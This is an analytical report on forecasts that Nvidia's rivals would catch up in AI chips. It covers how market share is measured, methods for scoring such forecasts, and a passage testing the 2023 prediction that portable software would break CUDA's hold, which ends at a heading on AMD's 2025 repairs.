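# Forecasts that rivals would catch up with Nvidia, and what their record means for governing AI through chips

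## What a chokepoint in AI chips is, and how Nvidia's share is measured

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI requires, which is mostly multiplying and adding many numbers at once. Companies use accelerators to train AI models and then to run them, which is called inference. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. Others include Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia has led this market throughout the current AI boom, and officials, analysts and competitors have forecast for years that a rival would soon catch up.

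Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips it needs. Export controls, chip tracking and on-chip checks all depend on a few firms and countries continuing to control the steps in making those chips. A forecast that Nvidia's rivals are about to catch up may therefore imply that these tools will stop working.

### How an accelerator comes to exist

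The first step in making an accelerator is designing it, and Nvidia leads this step. Its engineers arrange billions of transistors into units that multiply numbers in parallel, and decide how much memory the chip will have and how it will connect to other chips. Its rivals are AMD, Huawei in China, and the cloud and AI companies that design accelerators for their own use, known as custom chips. Google, for instance, designs the architecture of the TPU and leaves the physical design and the dealings with manufacturers to the chip company Broadcom.

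Programmers then need software that turns an AI model into instructions the chip can execute. Nvidia leads here too, through CUDA, its proprietary software for programming its GPUs, on which developers first built most AI code. In Koh (2026), *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, the Omdia analyst Su Lian Jye says CUDA's ready-made functions save programmers from coding complex operations from scratch. But a company that builds its products on CUDA ties its code to Nvidia's hardware, which makes switching troublesome even when a rival's chip is cheaper or faster.

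Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers data on the AI industry. SMIC is the leading foundry in China. A foundry builds circuits layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer, which is then cut into individual dies. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that print with it.

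A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it too slowly, so leading accelerators need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* compares memory to a motorway, with 64 lanes for an ordinary memory module and 2,048 for one stack of the newest HBM. Traffic moves at about the same speed on both, so the stack delivers some 40 times as much data. The leading HBM makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

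A circuit board cannot carry 2,048 lanes to a chip because its wires are too wide and too far apart. The last step, advanced packaging, solves this by mounting the logic die and the HBM stacks together on a slab of silicon wiring. TSMC also leads this step, with a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI counts logic dies, HBM and CoWoS packaging as the three critical inputs to a frontier accelerator. A designer who runs short of any one of them cannot ship accelerators.

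### What can erode

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain held by so few firms or countries that whoever controls it can deny it to others. EUV lithography is the clearest case, with one supplier, and TSMC's hold on leading-edge manufacturing comes close. Nvidia's position in design and software is less obviously a chokepoint, since a customer Nvidia refuses might turn to another designer.

Nvidia "losing its grip" can refer to its market share, its technical lead, or a government's power to deny chips to another country. One can change without the others. When Google installs a million TPUs in place of Nvidia GPUs, Nvidia loses share. But an American company designed the TPUs, TSMC made them, and Washington can forbid their export as it can with Nvidia's chips.

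An export ban can reduce Nvidia's market share without changing its technical lead. Koh notes that the United States bars Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin GPUs from China, and that the controls add to demand for chips from Huawei and Cambricon, Chinese designers that mainly serve their home market. A rival could also take the technical lead but gain little share, because customers have years of code written for CUDA. And the power to deny chips can weaken without a visible change in share or lead. American authorities have been examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, helped evade the export controls. Any chips smuggled this way would appear in the statistics as ordinary Nvidia sales.

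The power to deny others chips matters most for governance, but most forecasts are about market share, partly because figures for it are available. Those figures need to be read with some care.

### Why estimates of Nvidia's share run from three-fifths to nine-tenths

Press reports in the second half of 2026 gave at least three figures for Nvidia's share. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site about Nvidia's rivals, put Nvidia's share at about 90% of the accelerator market. Koh cited industry estimates of around 80% of high-end data-centre chips. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put it at about three-fifths of AI computing power.

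Much of the gap arises because some counts include chips that companies make for themselves and others don't. The merchant market consists of accelerators that vendors offer to any buyer, so it excludes custom chips that their designer keeps. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the last three months of 2025 in H100-equivalents, which express a chip's peak computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s. The last column below recalculates the shares without Google and Amazon.

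| Designer | Shipments, Q4 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share of all five | Share without Google and Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | 89% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% | – |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% | 7% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% | – |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% | 4% |

The same shipments give Nvidia two-thirds of the market if custom chips are counted and nine-tenths if they are left out. Huxiu does not define the market in which it gives Nvidia 90%, so its figure may omit custom chips, and that omission alone would be enough to explain the difference. Huxiu also reports that Google and Amazon have begun selling their chips to outside customers, which makes the line between merchant and custom chips harder to draw. A count of the merchant market that still excludes those chips will cover less and less of what buyers can choose from.

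Nvidia's lead looks larger in revenue than in computing power, even when custom chips are counted. Epoch AI records $111.0 billion of computing revenue for Nvidia in the nine months to October 2025, and estimates that Google spent roughly $12 billion on TPUs in the whole of that year. That is a ratio of more than nine to one, compared with about three to one for computing power in the table above. The ratios differ because Nvidia charges more for the same computing power. Its gross margin is about 75%, so its customers pay four times what a chip costs to make. Broadcom's margin on TPUs is nearer 60%, so Google pays two and a half times the cost. Amazon pays even less, since by the same estimates a Trainium2 costs it about $4,000 and has two-thirds of the rated speed of an H100, for which Nvidia's customers paid over $20,000. Revenue share is therefore a better guide to who profits from the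 AI boom than to whose chips do the computing.

Counting units also misleads because one accelerator may do several times the work of another. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but that their combined computing power doubled, since the newer chips were more powerful.

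Computing power is the most useful of these measures for governance because it covers custom chips, does not depend on profit margins, and tracks what AI developers can do with the hardware.

### Epoch AI's series and its limits

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database is the most complete public record of computing power by designer. It estimates how many accelerators each large designer has sold or delivered. By its estimates, Nvidia's share of all the computing power delivered since the start of 2022 fell from 100% early that year to 65% by the end of 2025, when Google's share was 18%. These cumulative shares can differ from shares of new shipments in any one quarter, although the two were almost equal for Nvidia at the end of 2025.

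The unit works as follows. For each type of chip, Epoch AI takes the peak number of operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that developers now widely use for inference and that major AI labs use in training, and divides it by the H100's:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed)

Google's seventh-generation TPU is rated at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. About 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips match one H100, so the 1.4 million that Amazon had installed by early 2026 equal roughly 930,000 H100-equivalents, or about 40% of the computing power of a million TPUs.

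These are theoretical speeds, so an accelerator gets full credit even if waiting for memory or running immature software keeps it from reaching them. CUDA plausibly helps programmers get more out of Nvidia's chips than they can out of other designs. If it does, Nvidia's share of useful work is higher than its share of H100-equivalents, which don't account for this effect.

Epoch AI tracks Nvidia from 2022, Google only from 2023, and the other designers from 2024. Nvidia therefore has 100% of the stock in early 2022, although Google had been producing TPUs for years by then. Nvidia's share drops each time a new designer is added to the data, whether or not the market has changed. Epoch AI starts a related analysis of who owns the world's accelerators in 2024 for this reason, noting that less than a year of past TPU data makes the totals unstable.

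The 65% share at the end of 2025 is much more reliable than the starting figure. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, everything sold before 2023 makes up about 3% of the stock three years later, so the missing early TPUs hardly affect the 65%. Forecasts can therefore be checked against the share at the end of 2025, but not against the fall of 35 points in under four years, which overstates how fast Nvidia lost ground.

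How far the 65% figure can be trusted depends on how Epoch AI estimates chip counts, because most companies do not publish them. For Nvidia, the analysts divide the company's reported revenue from computing products among chip models, using remarks on earnings calls, and then divide each portion by an estimated average price. They could check the result against a statement by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, in late 2025. He said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million GPUs of the next generation, Blackwell, by October 2025, excluding China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate was 15% too low, which is respectable for a calculation of this kind.

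Estimating Google's figure takes more steps. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2024 fiscal year and has said that custom accelerators make up 65 to 70% of such revenue, or $8 to 8.5 billion. Subtracting the roughly $1 billion that Meta reported spending with Broadcom leaves $7 to 7.5 billion for TPUs. To convert this into a number of chips, the analysts estimate the production cost of each TPU generation, add Broadcom's margin, and divide the revenue by the resulting price. Each step is uncertain, and Google has not disclosed figures that could be used to check the result.

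Outside estimates of chip numbers can be wrong when the company hasn't published its own figure. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated from satellite images of data centres and analysts' reports that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon put the number at 1.4 million, and Epoch AI revised its data.

The total stock at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which Nvidia's 65% is 13 million. The mistake over Trainium2 would have lowered Nvidia's share by about two points. An error in Google's total could have a larger effect. Most of Epoch AI's confidence intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and if Google's total were off by that much, Nvidia's true share would be between 60% and 69%. This range is probably too wide, since errors in individual quarters partly cancel out in a running total. Still, a forecast that differs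 from the measured share by three points may be correct.

The data omit some chips, including Meta's and Microsoft's custom designs, Intel's accelerators and those of the start-ups. Epoch AI thinks these make up less than 10% of the world's stock. If they made up a full 10%, Nvidia's share of the total would be about 59%. The data also count chips when they are delivered, which is before they are in use. Epoch AI has estimated that perhaps 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running.

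### A falling share of a growing market

None of this has slowed Nvidia's sales. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. That is about seven times its data-centre revenue for the whole of its 2023 fiscal year, which ended in January 2023 and brought in $15.0 billion.

Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a vendor whose share drops from 80% to 65% within a year still sells about twice as much computing power as before. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, about double Google's figure for the last quarter of 2025. If the overall trend held over those nine months, Google's share stayed the same, so a forecast that a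 rival's sales will double can come true without the rival catching up.

Nvidia's revenue also shows that the company can lose share in one country without much harm. It expects $130 billion in the following quarter, and that outlook assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Of the $107.6 billion, $60.1 billion came from hyperscale customers, the operators of the largest clouds. Google and Amazon, whose chips account for most of the computing power that Nvidia does not supply, are still among its main buyers.

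## How a forecast of catch-up can be scored

Market share figures can settle a forecast only if the forecast is specific enough to be proved wrong. "Nvidia's lead is eroding" is too vague because it sets no date, so someone who made the claim in 2022 could still defend it in 2032. It also doesn't specify whether the lead is in revenue, chip speed or the number of programmers who use CUDA.

### What a forecast has to state

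Forecasting websites face this problem constantly because they have to decide who was right. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test named after the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant who could see the future could say definitively whether the event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" does poorly on this test, so Metaculus suggests replacing it with narrower questions, such as whether the United States will lose first place in the IMF's annual GDP rankings before 2050.

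A forecast about chips needs five things to pass the test. Here is one way to supply them for "the lead is eroding":

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Date on which the forecaster made it | 5 December 2026 |
| Horizon | To 31 December 2027 |
| Measure | Nvidia's share of the computing power delivered worldwide during 2027, in H100-equivalents, including custom chips |
| Threshold | 50% or less |
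| Source for the outcome | Epoch AI's chip sales database or, if that closes, company filings |

A forecast's date matters because it sets the starting point. The starting figure and the outcome must also use the same measure. An analyst who compares Nvidia's earlier share of the merchant market with its later share of all computing power will find a fall that may never have happened.

The source needs a fallback in case it fails. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never gave it, so the official answer was "no".

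Few past forecasts are this well specified. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. Some were precise, such as a 1987 forecast that 52.0% of German women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. Others were vague, such as a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which leaves open how accurate they had to be. Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. One from 1980 said that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but researchers who tried to check it found two sources, neither with a figure for 2000.

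### Sales, share and self-sufficiency

Forecasts of catch-up make three kinds of claim, and each needs different evidence.

A sales claim is a forecast that a rival will sell a given amount, such as $10 billion of accelerators in a year. Company accounts can often show whether it came true. But in a growing market, reaching that amount implies little about the leader's share.

A share claim is a forecast that the leader's market share will fall to a given level. Checking it requires an estimate of the whole market, including custom chips.

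A self-sufficiency claim is that a state cut off from supply will make enough chips of its own. This kind of claim bears most directly on governance, because a state that makes enough for itself no longer has to fear being refused chips. It is also the hardest to check, because "enough" depends on demand. If China's companies buy fewer accelerators because they cannot get the ones they want, domestic chips make up a larger share of purchases even if Chinese factories produce no more. China could therefore supply 80% of its own market and still lack the computing power its AI developers want.

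### Five grades

Every forecast in the six cases that follow gets one of five grades.

| Grade | Rule |
|---|---|
| Came true | The outcome reached the threshold by the date |
| Came true late or in part | At least half of the predicted change happened by the date, or all of it happened within twice the original horizon |
| Failed | The date has passed and neither of the rules above applies |
| Not yet due | The date falls after early December 2026 and the outcome has not yet reached the threshold |
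| Too vague to score | Reasonable readings of the forecast lead to different grades |

For a forecast that the leader will stay ahead, "came true" means that its share stayed above the stated level until the date.

The last rule follows Muehlhauser's point that an imprecise forecast can still be judged if all reasonable readings of it are true or all are false. For example, "Nvidia will still be a major chip company in 2025" is vague, but it came true on any reasonable reading.

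Forecasts have been scored with partial credit before. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) asked ten senior army scientists to rate 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average rating was 0.76, 81% of the forecasts were at least half true, and 89% pointed to a line of research that was still active and had made significant progress. Measured accuracy therefore depended on the scoring rule, which is a good reason to choose the rule before looking at the outcomes.

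The allowance for lateness is generous. Kott and Perconti cite a study by Fye and colleagues that counted a forecast as correct only if the event came within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made two years ahead, that is about seven months, while the rule above allows two years. A looser rule suits chips because a government relying on the chokepoint would have to deal with a rival even if it arrived two years late.

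No outcome can disprove a forecast that a rival "could" take a fifth of the market. Kott and Perconti made such hedged forecasts scorable by turning them into assertions that the event would happen. This holds forecasters to more than they said, so a failed hedged forecast should count for less than a failed firm one.

### Did the forecast beat assuming no change?

A grade doesn't show whether the forecaster knew anything. Someone who says every year that Nvidia's share will hardly move may often be right without having studied the market at all. A skill score deals with this by comparing a forecast with one that takes no effort. The comparison here is the no-change baseline, which assumes that the share will stay where it was when the forecaster spoke:

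S = 1 − |F − A| / |B − A|

F is the forecast, A the outcome and B the no-change baseline. The vertical bars mean that only the size of each error counts. *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) calls the fraction the relative absolute error. A perfect forecast has an S of 1, and one that is only as accurate as the baseline has an S of 0. A forecast that is less accurate than the baseline has a negative S, with no lower limit. EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for weather forecasters, says that with a negative score "one might as well use the standard forecast instead".

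Suppose Nvidia has 90% of a market, an analyst forecasts 70% in two years, and the share turns out to be 85%. The forecast was off by 15 points and the no-change baseline by 5, so S = 1 − 15/5 = −2. The analyst was right that the share would fall, but the forecast's error was three times as large as the baseline's.

The score S depends only on k, the predicted change divided by the actual change: S = 1 − |k − 1|. The analyst predicted a fall of 20 points and the actual fall was 5, so k is 4 and S is −2. A forecast beats the baseline only if k is between 0 and 2, meaning it has the right direction and predicts less than twice the actual change. When exactly half of a predicted change happens, k is 2 and S is 0, which is why "in part" in the grades starts at half.

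The formula is unreliable when the share barely changes. If the share had ended at 89%, the same forecast would have had an S of −18, and at 90% the formula would divide by zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, argue that this happens often with real data. Armstrong and Collopy limited extreme values by capping the ratio at 10, which stops S from falling below −9, and the difference between −9 and −18 means very little in any case.

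Sales forecasts raise a different problem, because the no-change baseline is too easy to beat in a fast-growing market. Suppose a rival sells 100,000 H100-equivalents in one year and forecasts 300,000 for the next. It then sells 250,000, which is about what it would sell if it kept pace with the recent growth of the whole market. Its S is 1 − 50/150, or 0.67, even though its forecast implied a gain in share and it gained none. S is therefore more informative for share claims than for sales claims.

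### Forecasts stated as probabilities

Some forecasters give a probability, such as an 80% chance that Nvidia's share will be below 50% by a certain date. These forecasts can be graded with the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

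The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the score for weather forecasts. His version adds up the squared differences for every possible outcome, so with two outcomes it is twice as large and runs from 0 to 2. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an example of ten rain forecasts with an average score of 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecast of 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

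Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. If an analyst thinks an event is 70% likely and says so, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Claiming certainty raises the expected score to 0.30, because the 30% chance of being completely wrong adds more to the score than the extra confidence removes.

Few forecasts about chips come with a probability. Muehlhauser notes that forecasters who mention their confidence tend to use words like "possibly" and "likely", which people interpret very differently. A scorer could treat "likely" as 70% and compute a Brier score, but the scorer would have chosen that probability, not the forecaster.

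### Which forecasts people remember

The forecasts that are easiest to find are not a fair sample. Memorable failures are likely to be over-represented, because a chip that the press called an "Nvidia killer" and that then flopped makes a better story than a modest sales target that a rival met. Muehlhauser describes similar cherry-picking in arguments about long-range forecasting, where people who think it works list the forecasts that look prescient and skeptics list the ones that failed badly.

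*Predicting the Next Big Thing* uses a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional forecasts to argue that correctly calling an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. This is probably because someone who predicts upheaval every year will be right when it comes, while more careful forecasters miss it.

A better method is to choose forecasts by who made them, before checking how they turned out. *The track record of futurists seems fine* describes a project that did this with Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, because these science fiction writers are not famous merely for having been right. For chips, this would mean taking every annual sales target that a company published, including the dull ones. This only partly solves the problem, because the record of old forecasts is incomplete and the ones that survive tend to be those that somebody later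 wanted to quote.

### What forecasters stand to gain

Most people who make forecasts about Nvidia's rivals stand to gain or lose from their forecasts. The rivals need customers and capital, and investors own shares in Nvidia or its rivals. Nvidia can gain from either forecast, because a secure lead reassures its shareholders and a warning that Huawei is catching up helps its case against export controls. Officials who defend those controls have a reason to give low estimates of Huawei's output, and officials in Beijing have a reason to give high estimates of China's progress.

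Research on other kinds of forecast suggests that such interests bias predictions. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) found that official forecasts of growth and budget balances in 33 countries were too optimistic on average, and more so three years ahead than over shorter periods. *Biased Surveys* (Gemmi and Valchev, 2023) found that professional forecasters overreact to information that only they have and underreact to information that everyone has. It found no such bias in forecasts made without strategic incentives, and attributes the bias to what forecasters gain by standing out. Analysts who cover Nvidia may have the same incentive, since one who repeats that Nvidia will probably stay ahead attracts little attention.

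A forecaster's self-interest can be hard to tell apart from sincere belief. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2009) sets out two explanations for overly positive share recommendations. Analysts may want to please a company's management and encourage small investors to buy, or they may be genuinely over-optimistic, perhaps because they chose to cover companies they already believed in. Either would make a forecast about a chip start-up too rosy, so an honest forecaster can still be biased.

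A forecast can also change what it predicts. If officials believe a warning that Huawei will soon make all the chips China needs, they may tighten controls on chipmaking machines and so prevent that outcome. The forecast would still be graded "failed", although its reasoning may have been sound.

### The outcome is an estimate too

In the worked example, the share ended at 85%. An error of three points either way is plausible for estimates like Epoch AI's, and would put the true share between 82% and 88% and S between −0.5 and −8. The analyst did worse than the no-change baseline across that whole range, but how much worse is uncertain.

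Revised data can change whether a forecast counts as correct. A forecast that Amazon would have received two million Trainium2 chips by early 2026 would have been correct by Epoch AI's first estimate but wrong by the much lower figure Amazon later published. Forecasts should be scored against the latest figure, and one that misses its threshold by less than the uncertainty in the data is a doubtful failure.

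### Why forecasts of no catch-up belong in the sample

If the sample contained only forecasts that a rival would catch up, many failed forecasts would make chokepoints look sturdier than they are. Forecasts that Nvidia's lead was safe, or that China could not make advanced chips, may have been wrong just as often. Kott and Perconti's list includes negative predictions, such as that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms. They also warn that they did not count technologies that arrived without being predicted, and say that this kind of miss is just as serious. A government makes the same kind of miss when it expects a chokepoint to hold and it doesn't.

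The skill score is no help in judging a forecast that Nvidia's share will stay exactly where it is. This is the no-change forecast itself, so S is 0 whether the share moves by one point or by forty. Such forecasts have to be judged by the grade instead.

### Why six cases cannot give a success rate

Each forecast reveals little about the forecaster, because the event either happens or it doesn't. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that this is why telling a good forecast of 70% from a poor one of 60% takes many questions. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a success rate of 70% from one of 60% takes about 180 independent forecasts. If two of six forecasts came true, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 70%.

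Averaging skill scores over a small sample adds its own bias. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, considers two equally good forecasters, whose skill relative to each other should be 0. When the score uses squared errors, its expected value is instead 1 − N/(N − 2), where N is the number of forecasts. For six forecasts that is −0.5, which would make a forecaster as good as the benchmark look clearly worse.

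The cases are also not independent. The boom in demand for AI, the limits on TSMC's capacity and American export controls affect nearly all of them, so a surprise in any of these would make many forecasts wrong together. Collecting more forecasts about the same events doesn't solve this, because ten estimates of how many chips Huawei will make in a given year are closer to one observation than to ten.

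## Forecasts that portable software would end the reliance on CUDA

Code written for CUDA ties customers to Nvidia, so some forecasts that rivals would catch up have relied on portable software, which would let the same code run at full speed on any company's accelerator. The best-known is *How Nvidia's CUDA Monopoly In Machine Learning Is Breaking* (Patel, 2023), which the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published in January 2023. Dylan Patel, who runs the firm, has since co-written several tests comparing AMD's chips with Nvidia's, and SemiAnalysis has supplied most of the public evidence for judging his forecast.

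### Why code written for Nvidia's chips is costly to move

Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a free Python framework. Their code is a sequence of operators, each a mathematical step such as multiplying two matrices. The chip carries out each operator by running a kernel, a small program written for that type of chip. Most kernels for Nvidia's GPUs are written in CUDA. A developer who moves a model to another type of chip can keep the Python code but needs to replace the kernels and the other chip-specific software beneath it.

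Supporting PyTorch's operators alone is a large job. Patel explains that their number grew to more than 2,000, largely because memory had become too slow for the processors. In a 2018 language model running on Nvidia's best chip of the time, matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time, since the other steps kept the chip waiting for data. PyTorch's developers reduced the waiting by adding operators that combine steps, so that the chip fetches and stores the data once. Nvidia's GPUs soon had a fast kernel for each new operator, but a start-up that wanted its chip to run any PyTorch model had to write more than 2,000 kernels of its own.

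New ideas need new kernels, and these usually appear on Nvidia's chips first. *AMD 2.0* (Patel, Chen and Nishball 2025) counts 4 million outside developers who build on CUDA. When the researcher Tri Dao published FlashAttention, a faster way to compute how the words in a text relate to one another in a language model, he released CUDA code with it. AMD's users waited several quarters for an optimised version. More people use CUDA code, so its bugs are also found sooner, and this attracts more developers.

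Nvidia and AMD also supply libraries of ready-made routines. A chip can multiply two matrices in many ways, and the fastest depends on their shapes. Nvidia's library picks a good method for most shapes. In 2024 AMD's usually picked a bad one, according to *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024). Users could correct this by having the machine test the alternatives, but that took an hour or two, and they had to repeat it after any small change to their code.

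Large models run on many chips that exchange results, so they also depend on a communication library. AMD's library, RCCL, is a modified copy of Nvidia's NCCL. Each time Nvidia rewrites NCCL, AMD's engineers must spend thousands of hours carrying the changes over. In late 2024 Nvidia's team could test on a cluster of 11,000 H100s, while AMD's team had steady access to fewer than 32 of its own MI300X GPUs.

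Developers need tools to find out why a program stalls or slows down. Nvidia's standard software package includes profilers, which show how long each kernel takes, and NCCL has a feature for diagnosing stalled communication. In 2024 AMD left its profiler out of the standard package, and in April 2025 RCCL still had no debugging features.

A rich company can pay for all of this work. Meta, for example, wrote its own kernels to run inference on the MI300X. But a smaller company, or a researcher who changes models every month, has to wait until somebody else does the work.

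### OpenCL and ROCm

People had hoped for portable software long before 2023. The Khronos Group, a consortium of technology companies, published OpenCL in December 2008, about a year and a half after the first full release of CUDA. It was an open standard for programs that could run on any company's processors, and Nvidia, AMD and Intel all supported it. But programmers still had to tune OpenCL code for each chip to make it fast. Nvidia meanwhile built CUDA libraries for neural networks, which the main AI frameworks relied on. Apple, which had first proposed OpenCL, declared it obsolete on its own computers in 2018.

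AMD introduced ROCm, its own open-source counterpart to CUDA, in 2016. ROCm's programming language, HIP, is so similar to CUDA that a tool called Hipify can translate CUDA code into it. PyTorch began to offer ready-made packages for ROCm in March 2021. Translation makes existing CUDA code easier to move to AMD's chips, but it leaves AMD following Nvidia's designs. Patel and his co-authors argued in 2024 that AMD could not expect to match Nvidia's software that way.

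Neither project came with a dated forecast precise enough to grade. When Patel wrote in January 2023, Nvidia's GPUs were still the only accelerators with fast kernels for all of PyTorch's operators.

### The forecast of January 2023

Patel predicted that CUDA would no longer be "the default software stack for machine learning models" and that Nvidia's lead would be "permanently weakened". As developers adopted portable tools, he expected buyers to choose chips mainly for their design and cost, and to care less about the convenience of Nvidia's software.

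The forecast relied on PyTorch 2.0, which was due for full release that March, and on Triton, a language and compiler from OpenAI for writing GPU kernels. Together they would handle a model in four steps:

1. PyTorch normally runs each operation as soon as it reaches it, which makes code easy to debug but means that the software cannot plan ahead. A new component, TorchDynamo, records the whole sequence of operations first. It worked on more than 99% of 7,000 popular PyTorch projects without any change to their code.
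2. PyTorch then rewrites the 2,000-odd operators in terms of about 250 basic ones.
3. A compiler called TorchInductor reduces these to about 50, decides which steps to combine and plans the use of memory.
4. Triton turns the result into code for a GPU.

A company with a new accelerator would then have to support about 50 operators. It could write a compiler for those and leave the rest to PyTorch.

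The weak point was the fourth step. Triton officially supported only Nvidia's GPUs at the time, although Patel expected this to change soon. It replaced some of Nvidia's closed libraries, such as cuBLAS, with open-source ones such as CUTLASS. But CUTLASS is also Nvidia's, and Triton's output was PTX, an instruction format for Nvidia's chips. The new tools therefore first made Nvidia's GPUs faster and easier to program. Patel reported that PyTorch 2.0 sped up training by 86% on Nvidia's A100. He expected larger gains on chips with less mature software, but those depended on AMD and others doing their part of the compiler work.

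The forecast lacks most of the details needed to grade it. Patel set no date, "permanently" gives no end date, and "default" could refer to what developers write, to the software underneath or to the chips that companies buy. The nearest thing to a deadline is the expectation that other companies' chips would soon work with Triton. Allowing a generous two years for that puts the deadline at about the end of 2024.

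### A five-month test of AMD's MI300X

On 22 December 2024 SemiAnalysis published the results of five months of tests, again with Patel as lead author. The tests compared AMD's MI300X, launched a year earlier, with Nvidia's H100 and H200. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory.

They measured matrix multiplication using the shapes from Meta's training of one of its Llama models, the speed of training four language models on one server and on two, and how fast the chips exchanged data. They wrote the models in ordinary PyTorch and used the compiler introduced in version 2.0. The tests therefore checked the 2023 forecast fairly directly, because they depended on a typical developer's code running on AMD's chip with little extra work.

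On paper AMD had the better chip. It was also cheaper to own, partly because customers usually connected it with less expensive networking equipment.

| | Nvidia H100 | AMD MI300X |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 192 GB |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 5.3 |
| Rated speed, 16-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 1,307 |
| Measured speed in matrix multiplication | about 720 | about 620 |
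| Measured as a share of rated | 73% | 47% |

The MI300X was 14% slower than the H100 at a task for which AMD rated it 32% faster. Reaching even that speed required a special software build by one of AMD's principal engineers, and the version ordinary users could download was even slower.

In the training tests, the H100 and H200 beat every public version of AMD's software on all four models. The gap was widest for models that departed from the most common design, such as Mistral 7B, which relates each word only to a window of recent ones. In August 2024, PyTorch had introduced a feature for such variants that saved developers weeks of writing kernels by hand. The feature worked immediately on Nvidia's GPUs but had serious bugs on AMD's until days before the article appeared. With two servers, the H100 was 10–25% faster than the MI300X. When 32 chips had to combine their results, the MI300X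 ran at half the H100's speed for messages of realistic size.

Some of the faults were basic. For a couple of months in the summer of 2024, AMD's version of PyTorch's standard attention kernel ran so slowly that a CPU would have finished part of the work sooner. Nobody at AMD noticed until a user reported the bug. AMD fixed another fault in its internal software in May but didn't release the fix to the public until October. The testers ran into no bugs on Nvidia's side.

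Patel and his co-authors concluded that "the CUDA moat has yet to be crossed by AMD". The portable layer let the same Python code start running on both chips, but it couldn't make up for slow kernels and poor testing underneath.

The verdict is firmer for ordinary buyers than for the largest ones. AMD asked for a delay so the testers could include an experimental build. With that build, the MI300X beat both Nvidia chips on two Llama models but lost on the smallest model. The MI300X also gave better training performance for its cost with custom builds, but worse with public ones. A customer of Meta's size can get custom builds and engineers from AMD. The tests also covered only training, whereas AMD's customers mostly wrote their own kernels for inference.

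### AMD's repairs in 2025

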